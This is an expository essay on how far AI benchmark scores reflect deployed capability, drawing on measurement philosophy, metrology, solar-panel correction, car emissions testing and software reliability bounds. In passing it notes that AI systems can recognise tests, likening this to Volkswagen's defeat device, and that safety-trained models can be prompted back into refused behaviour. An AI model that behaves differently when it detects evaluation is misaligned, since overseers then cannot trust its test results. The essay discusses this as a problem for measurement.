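# Measuring a learned system's true capability when test conditions differ from deployment conditions

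## What a capability measurement claims

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Most are benchmarks, in which testers fix a set of tasks, run the system on each one, score the results by a fixed rule and publish the average. Developers use the averages to guide training, companies use them to choose a product, and lawmakers have begun to use them too. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. Developers, companies and lawmakers all want to know how a system will perform in future runs, mostly on tasks that no tester chose.

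A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read a code repository, edit files and run programs. Suppose one completes 72 of 100 tasks on a public benchmark but only 35 of 100 on a company's own code. It is hard to say which figure measures the agent's capability.

Those numbers are invented, but gaps of that size do occur. In 2026 four models scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on the leaderboard of DeepSWE, a benchmark of original programming tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested the same four models on 100 change requests that practising engineers had written for large codebases. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3%, GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 40.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about a third. These drops can't be attributed to unfamiliar code alone, because the testers had picked the final tasks for being hard for current models. They also gave partial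 credit, whereas DeepSWE scores pass or fail, and they let each model use its provider's own tool interface, whereas DeepSWE allows only a single command-line tool.

Results from company code look worse still. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) tested 11 combinations of model and surrounding software on 43 production tasks from mature enterprise repositories, and the best combination delivered the whole request 14.0% of the time. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 92.2% on SWE-bench Verified, long the standard public benchmark for coding. The difference between the two numbers isn't useful, because the tasks differ, the systems may differ, and full delivery of a long request is a stricter standard than a fix that passes its tests.

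A learned system is one whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules its designers wrote. The set-up is everything around the model in a run: the prompt, tools, memory handling, machine resources, and limits on time and text. The harness is the software in the set-up that passes tasks to the model and carries out the model's actions. Capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, and propensity is what it tends to do when it could do several things. A model that could write a computer virus but refuses every request for one has the capability but lacks the propensity. Deployed performance is how well a system does the tasks it is actually used for, in the set-up in which it is used.

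Write V(S, c) for the average success of system S under conditions c. The conditions have four parts: the set-up, the mix of tasks, the scoring rule, and what the system can tell about its situation, for instance whether the prompt looks like an exam. If the tasks fall into kinds, then

V(S, c) = Σ p(t) × s(S, t, c),

where the sum runs over the kinds t, p(t) is the share of kind t in the mix, and s(S, t, c) is the system's average score on that kind. The benchmark gives V at one c and the company wants it at another. The 37 points between them may come from any of the four parts or from several together.

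Changing one part of a measurement, such as the scoring rule, can greatly change the result. Vrdoljak and colleagues scored the same runs of four weaker models in two ways. The models scored between 1.0% and 3.8% when only perfect solutions counted, and between 32.2% and 40.0% with partial credit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes an instrument's reading, such as the digits on a display, from the result, which is a claim about the object and depends on assumptions about how the instrument works. For the coding agent, the reading is "72 of 100". The claim that it will finish about seven in ten of our requests is about the measurand, the quantity we intend to measure, and does not follow from the reading alone.

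### Three meanings of "true capability"

People who ask for a system's true capability may want any of three quantities.

One is the best achievable performance, meaning the highest V(S, c) that any permitted set-up can reach on fixed tasks under a fixed scoring rule. Anyone worried about misuse needs this figure, since a determined attacker will look for a good set-up. The set-ups have to be restricted because an unrestricted one could include a file of answers. The search for this maximum is called elicitation.

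The company instead wants the average in a stated use. This is V(S, c) for a single c that specifies the requests, harness and budget.

Researchers often want to measure a latent ability, a number that can't be observed directly, so a statistical model infers it from the pattern of successes and failures across many tasks. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer-science research tasks, fits an ability index for 12 agents and a matching difficulty index for the tasks. Researchers value such a number because a good one would predict a system's results on tests it has never taken.

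The three can rank the same systems differently. An invented example has two systems, two kinds of task, and two permitted set-ups, one basic and one extended with more tools and a larger budget.

| Success rate | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic set-up, routine tasks | 80% | 90% |
| Basic set-up, hard tasks | 20% | 30% |
| Extended set-up, routine tasks | 90% | 92% |
| Extended set-up, hard tasks | 70% | 48% |

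On a test with equal numbers of routine and hard tasks, A averages 50% in the basic set-up and 80% in the extended one. B averages 60% and 70%. A therefore has the higher best achievable performance, 80% against 70%. But if a company uses the basic set-up for work that is four-fifths routine, A scores 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68% and B scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78%, so the company should buy B. If the company pays for the extended set-up, A scores 86% and B about 83%, and A stays ahead until routine work makes up roughly 92% of the total.

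A latent ability computed from the basic runs would rank B first, since B does better there on both kinds of task. In the extended runs, A does better on hard tasks and slightly worse on routine ones. No single ability number can reproduce that pattern, because in the usual models the system with higher ability has the better chance of success on every task.

Real rankings change in the same way. In *FrontierCS 2*, the leading agent changes with the cost budget for each run. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen and Sun (2026) compared the official rankings of eight submissions on two benchmarks for making code faster. The rankings disagreed on the order of 9 of the 28 pairs. Chen and Sun conclude that rank depends strongly on the scoring rule, but the benchmarks also set different tasks, which may explain some of the disagreements.

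Validity, a concept from psychological testing, describes how well a score supports a claim about any one of these quantities. A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the ability it is meant to measure and not something else, such as memory of published answers. It has ecological validity to the extent that its tasks and conditions resemble those in which people will rely on the ability. A benchmark could measure programming skill well and still have little ecological validity for a company whose work is mostly database migrations.

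Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish a criterion, which a tester can measure directly, from a construct, which a tester can only infer. Suppose a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Claiming that it will also do well on textbook linear algebra concerns a criterion, so the inference is small and anyone can check it. The claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert concerns a construct and needs far more support from the same 15 answers. They conclude that a claim based on an imperfect test should be narrowed to what the test supports, not that the test is worthless. Vrdoljak and colleagues narrow the claim for their own benchmark in this way. They write that it measures whether an agent working alone in an offline repository can turn a short ticket into a change that an expert maintainer's grader accepts, and that it does not rank coding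 products or overall model quality.

### Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis

The fullest account of what it means for a system to be able to do something is *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024). They begin with the view, which they think most practitioners hold, that a model can do X if there are some background conditions, such as a wording of the prompt, under which it reliably does X. This view rightly allows that a model can have a capability and still fail under some conditions. Someone who can tell Ming vases from forgeries does not lose the ability when the lights are dim, and a model that fails with a poor prompt may do well with a better one.

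The account handles success badly because a system can give correct answers without having the capability being tested. A person who has memorised which vases in a room are fakes can sort them perfectly without being able to detect a forgery. In Harding and Sharadin's example for language models, a user tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The correct answer doesn't show whether the model can add. Coding benchmarks have the same problem on a larger scale. According to Vrdoljak and colleagues, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 after an audit found faulty tasks and evidence that frontier models had memorised reference solutions.

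Harding and Sharadin's remedy is to add the condition that the model is trying. A model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds across X tasks when it tries to do X. By "trying" they mean that the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at doing X, and they make no claim about the model's intentions.

They define an attempt with a behavioural test. An output counts as an attempt at X if it changes when the tester alters something that matters to X and stays the same when the tester alters something that does not. For addition, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, while rewording the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not. The model instructed to output 57 fails the first half of the test, and a model instructed to output a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second.

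To test whether a model can do X, the tester turns X into many tasks, each with a success condition, and runs them under several sets of background conditions. The tester then discards every output that a pre-registered test does not count as an attempt. If the remaining outputs are reliably right under at least one set of conditions, the model can do X. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 requests and gets 54 of the other 60 right. Its plain average V is 54%, but its success rate on attempts is 90%.

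The separation is useful for safety training. Developers commonly train models on human preferences to make them decline harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin interpret this training as mostly changing how often a model tries, while leaving its success when it tries intact, which is why a clever prompt can bring the behaviour back. They recommend reporting the propensity to try separately. A content filter that blocked every harmful output would instead remove the ability in that deployment but leave the model's general ability intact, much as a vase in thick bubble wrap remains breakable.

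The boundary between a system and its test conditions is partly a matter of choice. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every possible next token. They count the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, the sampling procedure that picks a token from the scores, the hidden instructions, the filters and the tools as background conditions. Their defense is that evaluators vary these things in practice. One group, for example, improved scores on a test of abstract reasoning by changing the tokenization. But they regard the boundary as largely a convention. In their view, whatever stays the same across all evaluations may as well belong to the model, and a sufficiently complex scaffold (the software that surrounds the model and links its calls) makes a new model. Scaffolds that complex are now close to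 the norm for coding agents, and *FrontierCS 2* ranks pairs of model and scaffold.

Their analysis also leads to an unusual view of fair comparison. Since the same prompt may hamper one model and suit another, they would test each model under the conditions in which it does best, using the "trying" clause to rule out prompts that contain the answer. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* instead runs every model in one plain terminal set-up, also for fairness. Both kinds of comparison are fair, but they measure different things. In the invented example above, B leads by 60% to 50% when both systems are tested in the basic set-up, and A leads by 80% to 70% when each is tested in its best set-up.

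The analysis has weak points, some of which Harding and Sharadin concede. For translation, almost any change to the input matters, so the second half of the behavioural test cannot be applied. They also discuss a model so thoroughly trained that no prompt could make it try to produce hate speech. Most people would say that the training had removed the ability, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. To fix this, they suggest requiring that some action that would produce the result be practically available to the model.

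A more practical worry is that the behavioural test can misclassify inability as lack of effort. An agent that loses track of one requirement in a long ticket will produce the same patch whether or not the requirement is there. The test would classify this as not trying, and discarding such runs would overstate the agent's ability. Even many failures cannot rule out an ability that success under one set of conditions would establish, because an untried set-up might have worked.

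### Is there a fixed value to read?

Harding and Sharadin describe a competence that stays the same while performance varies with circumstances. This is close to realism about measurement, the view that a quantity has a value regardless of whether or how anyone measures it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, realists argue that without this assumption, scientists could not make sense of error, which is the distance between the measured value and the real one. They also argue that it would be unclear why different methods so often agree.

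Operationalism is the rival view that the operations used to measure a quantity give the concept its meaning. Its well-known problems are that it makes every procedure automatically reliable and creates a separate concept for each one. The philosopher Carl Hempel added that it cannot define dispositional terms such as "soluble in water", which is true of a lump of sugar even when the sugar is dry. Capability is also a dispositional term. Conventionalism, a milder position, allows for choice without reducing the concept to the procedure. The physicist Ernst Mach observed that thermometer fluids expand at different rates that are not proportional to one another, and held that there is no fact about which expands evenly until people choose a standard fluid. A standard harness might play a similar role for AI.

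Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, leans toward operationalism, holding that what counts as AI capability depends on the measuring operations and scales that people choose. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, goes further. She argues that the prompt is part of the measuring apparatus, rather than a way to retrieve answers already stored in a language model. On her view, variation between prompts is evidence and not just noise, and researchers should study the interaction with the model rather than the model alone. She draws an explicit analogy to quantum physics, where measurement does not simply uncover values fixed beforehand. Her evidence comes largely from survey questions about values. In 2022, for example, language models often responded to "How important is religion in your life?" and a slightly reworded version as if they were separate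 questions.

That evidence applies only partly to skills, because a skill can be checked against facts outside the conversation. The sum 23 + 34 has a correct answer, and a patch either breaks the company's software or does not, but no outside fact settles how important religion is to a language model. The prompt can therefore change how often a model is right without changing what counts as a correct answer.

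Realism about capability is also partly right. A model with fixed parameters computes one function, so for every fully specified c there is a fact about V(S, c), even if nobody ever runs the test. But those values need not reflect a single underlying number. The encyclopedia notes that a realist about measurement may accept real relations without real underlying properties, and that seems the safest position on capability. How success varies with conditions is a real feature of the system. A single figure comes either from choosing a c or from a statistical model, which is justified only if it predicts new results.

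What a tester does depends on which view they take. Given scores of 72% in one harness and 60% in another, a realist in the strong sense asks which is nearer the truth, looks for the source of the error, and tries to correct the score. An operationalist treats the scores as results about two different things, reports each with its conditions, and tests the system on the company's codebase to learn how it performs there. A tester who follows Harding and Sharadin keeps looking for a better set-up and checks whether the system was attempting the task when it failed. Correction takes much less work than the other approaches if it works, but it needs a rule for how far each condition moves the score, like those engineers have for influence quantities such as an instrument's temperature.

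## How engineering corrects for test conditions, and where its own tests fail

Engineers can correct a steel rod's measured length for temperature because steel lengthens by about 12 millionths of its length for each degree Celsius it warms. Suppose a rod measures 1,000.12 mm in a workshop at 30 °C, and the drawing calls for 1,000 mm at 20 °C, the temperature at which engineers conventionally state lengths. The ten-degree difference accounts for the extra 0.12 mm, so engineers can tell that the rod is the right length without cooling it.

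### Readings, results and influence quantities

Metrology is the science of measurement, and eight international organisations maintain its official vocabulary through the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). According to the vocabulary's entry for *indication*, a reading may be a different kind of quantity from the one the user wants. For example, a mercury thermometer shows the height of a column of mercury, while its user wants the temperature. A measurement result usually includes a margin, as in "this parcel weighs 150 grams, give or take 1".

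The JCGM defines calibration as an operation with two steps. A laboratory first records what an instrument reads for standards whose values it already knows, then uses that record to convert later readings into results. Suppose a scale reads 100.4 g for a 100 g standard weight and 200.8 g for a 200 g one. It reads 0.4% high, so a parcel that reads 150.6 g weighs 150.0 g. Weighing the parcel many times would not have revealed this error. Averaging repeated readings usually lowers the uncertainty, as the JCGM notes, but every reading on this scale is too high by the same fraction, and so is the average. Similarly, running a benchmark ten times gives a more stable average score but doesn't remove the harness's effect on that score.

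The scale may also read differently on a hot day. If the same parcel reads 150.6 g at 20 °C and 150.9 g at 30 °C, the 0.3 g difference is what the JCGM calls *variation due to an influence quantity*, the change in reading when one influence changes while the measured value stays the same. A calibration done at 20 °C would then give a slightly wrong weight at 30 °C. For this reason, the entry *influence quantity* (2001) in Electropedia, the electrical engineers' standard dictionary, makes any result conditional on the user knowing whether the influences lie within the specified range.

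The JCGM distinguishes reference operating conditions, which are prescribed for evaluating an instrument or comparing results, from rated operating conditions, which must hold for the instrument to perform as designed. A laboratory might evaluate a scale at between 19 and 21 °C, while the maker promises the stated accuracy from 10 to 35 °C. At −5 °C the scale still displays a number, but no one guarantees its accuracy. A standard harness gives AI testers a set of reference conditions. Rated conditions for an AI system would be harder to write, because they would have to name the range of prompts, tools and tasks over which someone had shown the score to hold.

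Metrology vocabularies define an influence quantity in two ways. OIML's *influence quantity* (2022), from the vocabulary of the International Organization of Legal Metrology, keeps the 1993 definition, which covers anything that affects the result other than the measurand, the quantity being measured. The entry *influence quantity* in the third edition of the JCGM's vocabulary (2008) is narrower, covering only what affects the relation between reading and result without affecting the measured quantity itself. In the JCGM's example of a micrometer, a precision gauge, measuring a rod, the micrometer's temperature is an influence quantity but the rod's is not, because a warm rod really is longer. The rod's temperature may instead belong in the definition of the measurand. The JCGM adds that its own guide to measurement uncertainty still uses the older, wider definition.

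AI tests have both kinds of disturbance. A grader that rejects a correct patch is like a warm micrometer, because the agent did the work and the reading is wrong. A time limit that stops the agent halfway is like a warm rod, because the agent did less. Correcting for the grader removes an error, while correcting for the time limit converts an accurate score under one limit into a score under another. The coding agent's 72% and 35% could both be accurate in this way. The wider sense therefore suits AI tests better, because a prompt, a tool or a budget changes a score mostly by changing what the system does.

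A measurement can also be uncertain because the quantity being measured is loosely defined. The JCGM's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2023), a draft of the fourth edition, gives the example of a sheet of material whose thickness varies from point to point. Unless the definition specifies where to measure, even a perfect gauge can't narrow "the thickness of the sheet" below that variation. The draft calls this definitional uncertainty and advises defining the quantity closely enough to make it negligible. System A in the earlier invented table averaged 50% in the basic set-up and 80% in the extended one, so "A's success rate" has 30 points of definitional uncertainty when no set-up is named, and more test runs can't reduce it.

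The vocabulary is still changing. The 2023 draft keeps the narrow sense of influence quantity, and according to ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), voting on a later draft ran from April to July 2026. The minutes of the JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record a proposal to define measurement uncertainty as the doubt that remains about a value after measurement, rather than as a parameter describing the spread of values. Two-thirds of about 450 respondents at a webinar liked the proposal, but half wanted more justification, and the drafters kept the old definition. After a workshop on AI in November 2025, according to the same minutes, the JCGM's uncertainty group concluded that metrologists and AI researchers need a shared terminology.

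### A solar panel away from the laboratory

A solar panel shows a full correction for two conditions at once. Manufacturers rate panels under standard conditions, which include sunlight of 1,000 watts per square metre (W/m²) and a cell temperature of 25 °C. Both are rare together outdoors, since strong sun heats the cells well above the surrounding air. Take a panel with a rating of 400 W that loses 0.35% of its power for each degree above 25. To a good approximation its output is

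P = P₀ × (G / 1,000) × [1 − 0.0035 × (T − 25)],

where P₀ is the rated power, G the sunlight in W/m² and T the cell temperature in °C. At 800 W/m² and 50 °C,

P = 400 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.0035 × 25) = 320 × 0.9125 = 292 W.

The weaker light costs 80 W and the heat another 28 W.

The formula also works in reverse, so an installer can check a panel against its rating on the roof, without taking it to a laboratory. An installer who measures 292 W under those conditions divides by 0.8 × 0.9125 = 0.73 and gets 400 W, which matches the label. If the meter shows 270 W, the same division gives 370 W, so the panel is dirty, damaged or below its rating.

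Heat acts on the panel as warmth does on the steel rod. It lowers the power the panel delivers, while the temperature of the installer's meter may distort the reading. The rating applies to one stated set of conditions, and the formula extends it to others.

### What the correction assumes

Power is voltage times current in any weather, so the installer and the manufacturer mean the same thing by it. But a coding agent's capability is defined partly by the test conditions, because the scoring rule determines what counts as success and the choice of tasks determines what counts as coding. Vrdoljak and colleagues got scores of a few per cent or over 30% from the same runs, depending on how they counted. A fixed factor can't generally convert one scale to the other, because the share of partial successes among the failures varies between systems.

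Engineers also know which conditions matter, and there are few of them. Besides brightness and cell temperature, a solar panel's output depends on the colour mix of the light, the angle of the sun and the dirt on the glass. Engineers can measure most of these with cheap instruments. An agent's score, however, may depend on the wording of a prompt, the format in which a tool returns its output, or the way the harness shortens a long history. There is no natural list of such conditions, and many of them have no scale on which one value lies halfway between two others.

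A tested law then describes how each condition affects output. Doubling the excess heat doubles the power loss, and the formula above assumes that the fraction lost is the same in bright and dim light. The coefficient depends on the type of panel, and it can change which of two panels delivers more power. At 50 °C in full light, a 400 W panel that loses 0.45% per degree delivers 355 W, while a 395 W panel that loses 0.26% per degree delivers 369 W. This causes no trouble, because the manufacturer measures the coefficient on a few samples and prints it on the data sheet, and it holds for every panel of that type wherever it is installed.

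A reversal in AI rankings is harder to correct for, because each system would need its own coefficients for each kind of task. In the invented table, moving from the basic to the extended set-up added 10 points on routine tasks and 50 on hard ones for system A, but only 2 and 18 for system B. A correction law saves work only if its coefficients carry over to cases that nobody has measured. Here, a tester would have to run each system in the new set-up to find the coefficients, and those runs would already give the answer.

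A solar panel produces the same current under a laboratory lamp as under sunlight of the same strength and colour, because its output does not depend on whether it is being tested. This assumption is so safe in most of physics that textbooks hardly mention it, but it failed for the diesel cars described below.

Finally, the panel on the roof is either unchanged since the test or has changed at a known rate. If it loses half a per cent of its power each year, the 292 W falls to about 277 W after ten years, and the installer can allow for that too. An AI model's fixed parameters don't wear out, but a provider may replace the model behind a product name, rewrite its hidden instructions or alter the harness. These changes don't follow a schedule that would let a tester subtract their effects.

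### How anyone finds the law in the first place

The figure of 0.35% per degree came from an experiment in which someone warmed a panel under a steady lamp and recorded its output at several temperatures. The experiment required a trustworthy thermometer. A thermometer depends on a law relating its reading to temperature, and the first people to establish that law had no thermometer to check it with.

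The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, from the Greek word for law. Nobody can observe temperature directly, so people infer it from something they can see, such as the volume of some mercury. This requires a law that connects volume to temperature. To test that law, an experimenter must know the temperature at several volumes, but can't know those temperatures without the law.

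Mach proposed choosing a standard thermometer fluid by convention. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, objects that this makes the choice look like mere convenience, when experiments constrained it. Scientists adopted the expansion of air as the standard in the mid-nineteenth century, after detailed comparisons showed that some fluids gave more reproducible results than others. They could make such comparisons without knowing the true temperature, because if two thermometers with the same fluid keep giving different readings for the same bath, at least one of them is wrong.

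Chang answers that people build the concept and the instrument together, in rounds. They began with the sensation of hot and cold, which gave a rough order. Thermoscopes, which show that something has become warmer without giving a number, matched sensation in most cases and corrected it in others. Numbered thermometers then corrected the thermoscopes. Better thermometers allowed sharper tests of the theory of heat, which led to still better thermometers. Each round keeps most of what came before it. The reasoning is circular only if it must start without any assumptions.

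Philosophers who favour a model-based account of measurement generalise this answer. As Tal describes their view, people obtain a result by building a simplified model of the object, the instrument and the surroundings together. From this model they derive a calibration function, which links possible values of the quantity being measured to possible readings and outside influences. The function may rest on detailed physics or treat the instrument as a black box, and the same reading can give different results under different models. They judge a model by its coherence, meaning that it should fit the background theory and results should agree across different instruments and surroundings.

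The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which this avoids circular reasoning. A mercury thermometer works by expansion, so using it to test whether things expand when heated appears to assume the answer. But an experimenter can check it against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which works by a different principle. The encyclopedia also gives the main reason for caution, which is that a bias shared by all the instruments would make them agree and still be wrong. Two coding benchmarks that draw on the same public repositories could agree for that reason.

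How much this difficulty affects AI testing depends on what the tester wants to know. A tester who wants an agent's success rate in a second harness can run the agent there. But measuring how much of an agent's latent ability a harness hides is circular, because it requires a value for that ability, and every value comes from a run in some harness. Rounds of mutual correction may help here, as they did with temperature. Tal doubts, though, that the same process can work for questionnaires about well-being, where ethical judgements affect what the questionnaire ought to measure. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt describe a related difficulty with concepts such as poverty, which have unclear boundaries and too many aspects to fit on one scale. According to the encyclopedia, they hold that such concepts need several measures, chosen for the purpose at hand. "Good at coding"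 looks more like poverty than temperature in this respect, although some narrower coding skill could turn out to fit a single scale.

### Official car tests and the road

Engineers have no formula that converts a car's official fuel consumption into what its owner will use, even though they understand the physics of a car at least as well as that of a solar panel. The official European test runs the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed schedule of speeds. On the road, consumption also depends on hills, wind, cold starts, luggage, air conditioning and above all the driver. Each has a known effect in isolation, but their mix over a year of driving depends on who drives the car and where, rather than on the car itself.

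One could instead apply an average correction, but it would look reasonable only for a while. *From Laboratory to Road*, a series by the research organisation International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), found that real-world carbon dioxide emissions of new European cars exceeded the official figures by about 8% for 2001 models and about 39% for 2017 models. For a car with an official figure of 120 grams per kilometre, the 2001 correction would give 130 g/km, but a typical 2017 car with that figure emitted about 167 g/km. The correction went out of date because manufacturers could see the test and had learned to use the latitude in its procedure, for example in how they prepared the car and set the test temperature.

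The European Union then introduced a longer and more demanding test cycle for all new cars from September 2018. The ICCT reported in 2024 that, in German data, the gap fell to about 8% in 2018 and grew again to about 14% by 2022. New cars in the Union now carry a device that records their fuel use. Using those records, the European Commission reported in March 2024 that petrol and diesel cars from 2021 emitted about 20% more on the road than in the official test. The 14% and 20% figures don't describe a trend, since the ICCT used figures that drivers submitted themselves and the difference may come partly from whose cars were counted.

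Plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or on fuel, did much worse. The Commission found that they emitted about 3.5 times their official figure. Most of the trouble lies in one assumption about use. The official value is a weighted average,

E = u × E_battery + (1 − u) × E_engine,

where u is the share of distance that the procedure assigns to battery driving. With invented round numbers, let the car emit nothing on the battery and 150 g/km on the engine. If u is 0.8, the average is 30 g/km. If the owner seldom plugs the car in and u is 0.3, it is 105 g/km, which is 3.5 times as much. Both measurements on the rollers could be perfect and the official figure would still be far off. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, analysed the European records in 2025 and put the real share at 27%, against an official assumption of 84%. It found that the ratio had risen to nearly five for cars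 from 2023.

This formula has the same form as the one for V(S, c), with the two ways of driving in place of the kinds of task. A car tester who knows the owner's true share can correct the figure by using that share in the average. But the share depends on the owner's habits, which no laboratory measurement of the car could reveal. Correcting a benchmark score can likewise require information about how the system is used that testing the system can't provide.

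### The cars that recognised the test

All of this assumes that the car behaves the same way whenever the conditions are the same. That assumption failed for Volkswagen's diesel cars in the United States, which contained software that detected the official test and switched to a cleaner mode until it ended. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported in its September 2015 notice of violation that the software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. These signals identified the test reliably because a car on rollers follows a published speed schedule and nobody turns its steering wheel. Outside the test, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that harm the lungs.

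The discovery came from road tests. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary Californian roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had met the limit on laboratory rollers. The third car, a BMW X5, mostly stayed at or below the limit, except on a hilly route.

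Each comparison in that study removed an innocent explanation. The BMW's results made faulty portable instruments unlikely and showed that a diesel car could meet the limit on those roads. The Volkswagens' clean results on the rollers ruled out broken exhaust systems. The remaining difference between the laboratory and the road was far too large for hills and traffic to explain. The team still had not shown that anyone had cheated, since a badly designed exhaust system might also have failed outside test conditions. Volkswagen offered technical explanations for more than a year, and admitted using the software only after regulators kept testing and refused to approve its next year's models.

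A formula for temperature, slope and speed could not have corrected the laboratory figure, because such a formula describes how one mechanism responds to changing conditions, and the car ran a different mechanism in the laboratory than on the road. More laboratory runs would only have made the wrong figure more precise. European regulators responded by changing the test. Since September 2017, new car models have had to pass a drive on public roads with portable instruments as well as the laboratory cycle. AI systems can also recognise tests, but unlike a car's software, they don't do so by following a rule that an engineer wrote and an investigator can find.

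### Reliability and the mix of use

The problem of test conditions in software engineering is closer to the one in AI. A program fails on some inputs and works on others, so its failure rate depends on which inputs it gets rather than on a physical condition such as temperature. John Musa, who worked on telephone systems at AT&T Bell Laboratories, based a testing method on this. In *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering* (1993), he proposed that developers first write an operational profile, which lists the operations a system performs and the probability of each. Testers then draw test cases in those proportions, so that the failure rate in testing estimates the failure rate in use.

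Musa built the profile in steps. A developer identifies the groups of customers, then the kinds of user within each group, the modes in which the system runs, the functions people use in each mode, and the operations that carry out those functions. At each step the developer estimates each item's share of use, from records of an earlier version where they exist. A telephone company, for example, has logged the calls through its exchange for years.

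An invented payment system shows what depends on the profile. It fails once in 10,000 ordinary payments and once in 100 refunds. If refunds make up a tenth of the work, the overall failure rate is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109,

or about one failure in 900 operations. A second shop buys the same software and half of its operations are refunds. Its rate is 0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.00505, about one in 200. No one has changed a line of the program. "One failure in 900" was never a fact about the software alone, and it holds only for the mix from which the testers sampled. Someone who knows the rates for each operation can reweight them to the second shop's mix, as long as both shops mean the same thing by a refund.

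A test that samples operations in proportion to use will hardly ever include one that occurs once in a million runs, even if it is an emergency shutdown. Testers who care about such operations have to test them far more often than the profile specifies, then weight the results down to match actual use.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the testers follow the profile and see no failures at all. The failure rate may be zero, or it may be small and the testers lucky. Let p be the true probability of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

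(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Any higher failure rate would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call this value an upper bound at 95% confidence. The bound is 3% after 100 clean trials and 1% after 300. The exact values are 2.95% and 0.99%, so the approximation is good enough for most purposes.

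The bound falls slowly, which matters when failures are rare and grave. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, applied the calculation to driverless cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to cover 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. That would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If one death occurs along the way, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the distance grows to about 435 million miles.

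That only compares the fleet's death rate with an upper limit. Estimating the actual rate to within 20% takes far more driving. The relative error in a count of k rare events is about 1/√k, and at 95% confidence the margin is 1.96/√k. Setting this to 0.2 gives k ≈ 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show, with the same confidence, that the fleet's injury rate is no higher than the human rate. Rarer failures take more miles to test for, and the most serious failures tend to be the rarest.

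Kalra and Paddock's distances also assume that the test miles resemble those the cars will drive after release, and that the cars stay the same throughout. If a fleet drives its 275 million miles in dry, sunny suburbs, the results are little evidence of how safely it drives in snow. Updating the driving software also creates, strictly speaking, a new system with no record. Engineers may have good reason to believe that the old evidence still mostly applies after a small update, but that belief rests on their understanding of the software, not on the number of miles driven.

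Aircraft software faces an even stricter target. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be extremely unlikely, and engineers commonly set the limit at one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this with the 3/n bound would take three billion hours of failure-free operation, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined ways to avoid this much testing and found that none worked. One is to fit a curve to the declining failure rate as programmers fix faults and then extrapolate, but this still takes an enormous amount of testing to support a claim at that level.

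Another way around the limit is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a majority vote of the outputs. If two versions each fail with probability 1 in 100,000 and fail independently, both fail together only once in ten billion trials. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986 with 27 versions of one program, which students at two universities wrote to the same specification. Across a million test inputs, several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict, since people tend to find the same parts of a problem hard. If even one failure in a hundred is common to both versions, the joint failure rate is one in ten million, a thousand times higher than the rate calculated by assuming independence. Butler and Finelli point out that showing independence at such low rates would take as much testing as showing the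 reliability directly.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar limit by asking what a clean record should lead a reasonable person to expect. Start with no opinion about the failure rate, so that every rate has equal weight. After t hours without failure, the probability of surviving another s hours works out as

t / (t + s).

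A system that has run for 10,000 hours (a little over a year) without failure therefore has an even chance of lasting another 10,000. Its chance of lasting a billion hours is about one in 100,000. Anyone who claims much higher reliability must be relying mostly on what they believed before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini accept that experience with similar systems, a simple design or a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification can justify some of that prior belief. They doubt that even all of these together can justify a claim as strong as one failure in a billion hours.

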